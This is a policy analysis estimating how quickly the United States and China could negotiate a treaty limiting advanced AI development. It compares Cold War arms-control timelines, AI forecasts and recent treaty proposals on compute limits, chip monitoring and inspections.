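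## Whether the fast precedents apply if advanced AI comes soon

If the United States and China presented a complete draft AI treaty in January 2027 and moved as fast as the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty, they would finish that July. At the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would finish in 2035, when AI may already be doing most AI research. The faster pace is plausible for a short agreement about AI that nobody has built yet, but much less so for the limits that researchers have proposed, because most of those restrict what companies already do and require inspections.

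### The time available

Forecasts of advanced AI vary widely, partly because they date different events:

- Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when a "weakly general" AI will pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test and a school maths exam. Its list of questions on AGI showed August 2028 in July 2026.
- The same list showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car.
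- Some independent experts expect AI to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.
- The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with unusually good forecasting records.

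The last definition is very demanding, which explains some of the gap. The institute also thinks recent test results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so the dates around 2050 are probably too late.

For a treaty that limits AI development, the most important date is when AI systems can automate research. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before then. Once such a system exists, a treaty would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

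The table assumes that governments table a complete draft on 1 January 2027 and then take as long as each earlier negotiation did:

| Pace | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| Seabed Treaty | September 2028 | March 2030 |
| Environmental Modification Convention | March 2029 | January 2031 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | June 2029 | September 2032 |
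| Law of the Sea Convention | December 2033 | July 2046 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | May 2035 | January 2040 |

Negotiators would finish a text before the earlier Metaculus date only at the Outer Space pace. At the Seabed pace, they would finish a month after it. At any of the four faster paces, the treaty would be in force by October 2032, though with only a few weeks to spare at the biological weapons pace. At the two slower paces, governments would still be negotiating then. If the forecasts around 2050 are right, even the Law of the Sea pace would be fast enough.

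The assumed start is optimistic, because neither government is known to have a draft. If a draft took 414 days, as the superpowers' identical texts on environmental warfare did, and negotiations then went as fast as those on the Outer Space Treaty, adoption would slip to late August 2028, the month of the earlier Metaculus forecast.

AI would also change during the talks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. They measure length by how long a task takes a skilled person. At that rate, AI could handle tasks two and a half to three times as long by the end of a negotiation like the Outer Space Treaty's, and 25 to 35 times as long by the end of one like the Seabed Treaty's.

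Delay also makes a limit on computing power harder to set. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for the eight years and four months that the chemical weapons talks took, a limit set at the end of the talks would have to be about 10,000 times lower than one set at the start to restrain the same AI.

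### Guest's four-year estimate

In 2023, Guest estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to sign an agreement restricting dangerous training runs, with a 90 per cent chance that it would take between two and eight years. He counted from a hypothetical point at which officials and the public in both countries are so worried about extreme risks from AI that very costly measures become politically possible.

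He began with the average length of five kinds of negotiation and weighted them by relevance:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
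| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

These are his corrected figures. An earlier version of the table listed the longest negotiation of each kind by mistake.

Guest then lowered his estimate from four and a half years to four. His main reason was that frightened leaders would hurry, although he thought they might also wait to learn which safety measures work. He also shortened the estimate moderately for better technology, such as language models that suggest compromises, and slightly for work done in advance. He lengthened it slightly because AI is somewhat harder to check than many of the weapons in his data, and slightly again because international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. He also allowed a few months between the rise in concern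 and the start of talks.

The inspection agreements account for about two-fifths of the average, and without them it would be 3.3 years. One reason to leave them out is that Guest counted their time from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its inspection agreement took effect, so the figure includes ratification and periods when nobody was negotiating. But they are the only one of the five groups made up entirely of agreements about inspection, which would probably take longest in an AI treaty. The five averages are not fully independent, because the other groups overlap. SALT I belongs to both of the first two, and the last is a subset of the fourth.

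Four years from January 2027 is January 2031, and the full range runs from 2029 to 2035. However, the concern Guest described may not have developed yet, since President Trump was still rejecting "brakes" on AI in September 2026. Even with that concern and a dedicated campaign for an agreement, Guest gave only a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously. Guest multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 per cent chance that talks with China would follow.

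Another forecaster, building on Guest's work, first guessed one to two years, because governments might agree in principle and settle the details later. The forecaster then adopted Guest's figure, because Guest had studied the question in more depth. The shorter guess seems reasonable for an agreement in principle but too short for limits that each side can verify, because the details left for later would include the inspections.

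### Why two governments might move quickly

The United States and China lead in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that China's models are about seven months behind American ones and ahead of everyone else's. The two governments could therefore agree on a text and then open it to other countries, as the superpowers did in the 1960s and 1970s.

Scher and colleagues think that if both countries stopped advancing, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That is longer than the fourteen months the superpowers needed to get their joint seabed draft through the United Nations. But it is also a deadline, because a country that has caught up can ask for concessions, as coastal states did over the law of the sea. Some countries that don't lead in AI already have influence. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make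 many of the most important chips and the machines that produce them, so an agreement to track new chips would need their governments' help.

American allies could speed the talks up or slow them down. Guest thought the most workable approach was probably for the United States to reach an informal understanding with its allies before negotiating with China. Consulting NATO took days for the seabed treaty, where the allies had little to lose, but years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain and France have AI companies, so they would probably behave more like West Germany did over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

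Fear could shorten talks on an AI treaty. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and the test ban followed nine months later. But the crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections, and the two sides agreed only when they left out underground tests. Fear seems to have made both governments more willing to accept a narrower treaty, and it may do no more than that in AI negotiations.

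A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would also resemble the fast treaties in forbidding something nobody has, so in principle governments should have to give up little. But developers cannot reliably predict which training run would produce superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues propose to ban every run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that amount, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. The US and Chinese governments would have to stop companies from repeating work they have already done, so the ban would restrict existing activity, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

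### Why AI resembles chemical weapons

AI is already useful to armies and businesses. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt that could last decades. They accept that their agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but reply that people could keep using today's AI and that the agreement would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. These allowances would help users much more than AI companies, whose investors are paying for the next model.

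Private companies also own most of the technology. AI companies have at least as much reason as chemical companies did to fear for their trade secrets, because a thief can copy a model much more easily than a factory. But there may be fewer people and places to monitor in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Some company leaders might also welcome limits. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at a public discussion in January 2026, although they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The chemical industry took the treaty seriously only once agreement looked likely, so AI companies' doubts could also fade if an agreement became likely.

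Inspection is probably the biggest obstacle. Supporters of a treaty point out that training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers and can be counted by governments. Satellites can find data centres, but neither satellite images nor chip counts show whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because methods of checking them remotely are still immature.

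The two governments also distrust each other. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the world is moving away from international agreements on AI and has few forums for top-level talks among all the important countries. The American–Chinese dialogue partly addresses the lack of forums by giving the two most important countries somewhere to talk. Distrust need not stop their experts from working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate* (2025) notes that rival countries often cooperate on AI research, although some people are suspicious of this.

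The superpowers hardly trusted each other when they signed SALT I, but they could count each other's missile launchers by satellite. An AI treaty would need either similar remote checks or enough trust to let inspectors in, and the two countries have neither for limits on training. The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker for a narrower promise, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, because neither side would be giving up a product or opening a data centre to inspectors.

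### What recent proposals ask for

Three recent papers show how much an AI treaty might have to contain.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. Companies could keep developing AI models above a set computing threshold as long as government safety institutes judged the risk acceptable. Otherwise, the government would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, and would ideally cover military models too.

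Scher and colleagues go much further in their draft of November 2025. It would ban the largest training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones. Governments would have to find their existing AI chips and put any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) under monitoring. The draft would also restrict research that would make AI more capable with less computing power.

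Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed a similar limit on training, and asks how it should end. The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments had not agreed on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

| Provision | Proposal | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
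| Governing council of the United States and China, which others can join | Scher and colleagues | Fast: superpowers' joint drafts |
| Technical details left to annexes | Scher and colleagues | Fast: liability rules left out of the Outer Space Treaty |
| Conditions for relaxing limits decided later | Finke | Fast: the same |
| Testing that builds on existing voluntary practice | Scholefield and colleagues | Partly fast: the 1963 space declaration |
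| Government access to the inner workings of models | Scholefield and colleagues | Slow: inspections of chemical plants |
| Ban on training runs of a size companies already use | Scher and colleagues | Slow: destruction of chemical weapons |
| Monitoring of existing chips | Scher and colleagues | Slow: declarations of chemical stocks |
| Inspection of suspected sites within 24 hours | Scher and colleagues | Slow: challenge inspections |
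| Limits on research | Scher and colleagues | Neither: the environmental treaty left research out |

The provisions in an AI treaty that resemble the fast treaties mostly concern who decides and which issues can be settled later, while those that would restrain AI development mostly resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention. Borrowing the procedure of the fast treaties would therefore save some time, but negotiators would still have to settle the hardest subjects.

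The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues is less demanding than those in the other two papers, and parts of it already exist. For example, British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But other countries would have to accept the results of tests they had not run. In early 2025 China had no official national safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

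Even supporters of an AI treaty disagree about its most important number, the amount of computation at which regulation would start. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Their own proposed treaty would leave the number to the safety institutes. That would shorten the main text, but governments would still have to agree on the number before the treaty could restrict anyone.

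The two-country council shows how a provision can speed up agreement by weakening the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text published online to accompany a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a council of 15 states that can order an inspection by majority vote. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially has two members and must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would presumably find this easier to sign, but it is close to the right of refusal that the Soviet Union once wanted for chemical inspections. The Scher version partly makes up for this by letting both countries' intelligence agencies make their own checks, and a refusal would look suspicious.

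Scher and colleagues propose an article that would let a member, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb AI facilities in another country, and would commit the other members not to treat this as aggression. This article would probably be harder to negotiate than any inspection rule, and none of the Cold War treaties compared here has a similar clause. Governments could leave it out without losing much, since, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

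Negotiators would not have to put all of this in one treaty. Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts, and suggest starting with information exchanges and confidence-building measures. That seems wise given the experience of the Law of the Sea package deal.

### Ways to save time

Governments could write much of the text before they are ready to sign it, as the chemical weapons negotiators did before the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspection. The existing AI drafts are less useful than they look, because their drafters describe many of the numbers as guesses and no government has agreed to the wording. It would help more to work out how to inspect a data centre without exposing a company's secrets, and to practise at real sites, as governments did at chemical plants. Guest considered several preparations and most favoured finding ways to monitor computing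 power. Preparation could shorten the technical work, which took five to eight years for chemical weapons, but could not make an unwilling government agree.

The two countries could also sign a short agreement first and add inspections later. This approach has a poor record, as the biological weapons treaty shows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better, because it required members to accept inspections and gave them no more than about two years to arrange the details. Even so, the richer countries in Guest's data took more than nine years on average.

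Scholefield and colleagues describe a more careful version, in which a broad first treaty lists the later agreements, sets dates for negotiating them and says how members will check compliance. The same paper ranks customs and financial records as the most practical source of evidence, followed by observation from a distance, inspections and, last, devices built into chips. A first agreement would be safest if it covered only what each side could check for itself, which would include a promise to declare large new data centres but not a limit on what happens inside them.

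A fixed term might make governments bargain less hard, since agreements without an end date have taken about twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Finke treats a time limit as a stopgap and points out that companies could spend the final months preparing to resume at full speed. If the agreement ends unless everyone extends it, the government keenest to resume has the most power when the term runs out. A five-year agreement that began in 2028 would expire in 2033, just after the later Metaculus date, when governments might need it most. Scher and colleagues would rather plan for a long halt that leaders could shorten, because five years might not be enough to make advanced AI safe. That plan is safer if governments accept it, but they would probably argue about it for longer.

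Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre. An easy exit makes signing less risky but gives the remaining members only four months to respond.

Finally, governments could apply a treaty provisionally, before they ratify it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the negotiating states agree, and governments did it with the 1994 agreement on seabed mining. For the four faster treaties, the wait between the vote and entry into force ranged from less than 10 months to more than three years, so this could save a lot of time. But a government can usually stop applying the treaty by notifying the others, and it may lack the legal power to restrict companies until its legislature acts. Guest still gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI agreement would be in force, or that governments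 would mostly be following it, within six months of signing. SALT II offers some support for this estimate, because both superpowers said they would respect its main limits even though the Senate never approved it, but the United States abandoned those limits in 1986.

Provisional application would help most if the United States and China negotiated with each other first. If they started in January 2027 and wrote a joint text as quickly as the superpowers did on environmental warfare, they could start applying it in February 2028, before asking any other country to join. If their talks went more like those on chemical weapons, they would have no text by then.
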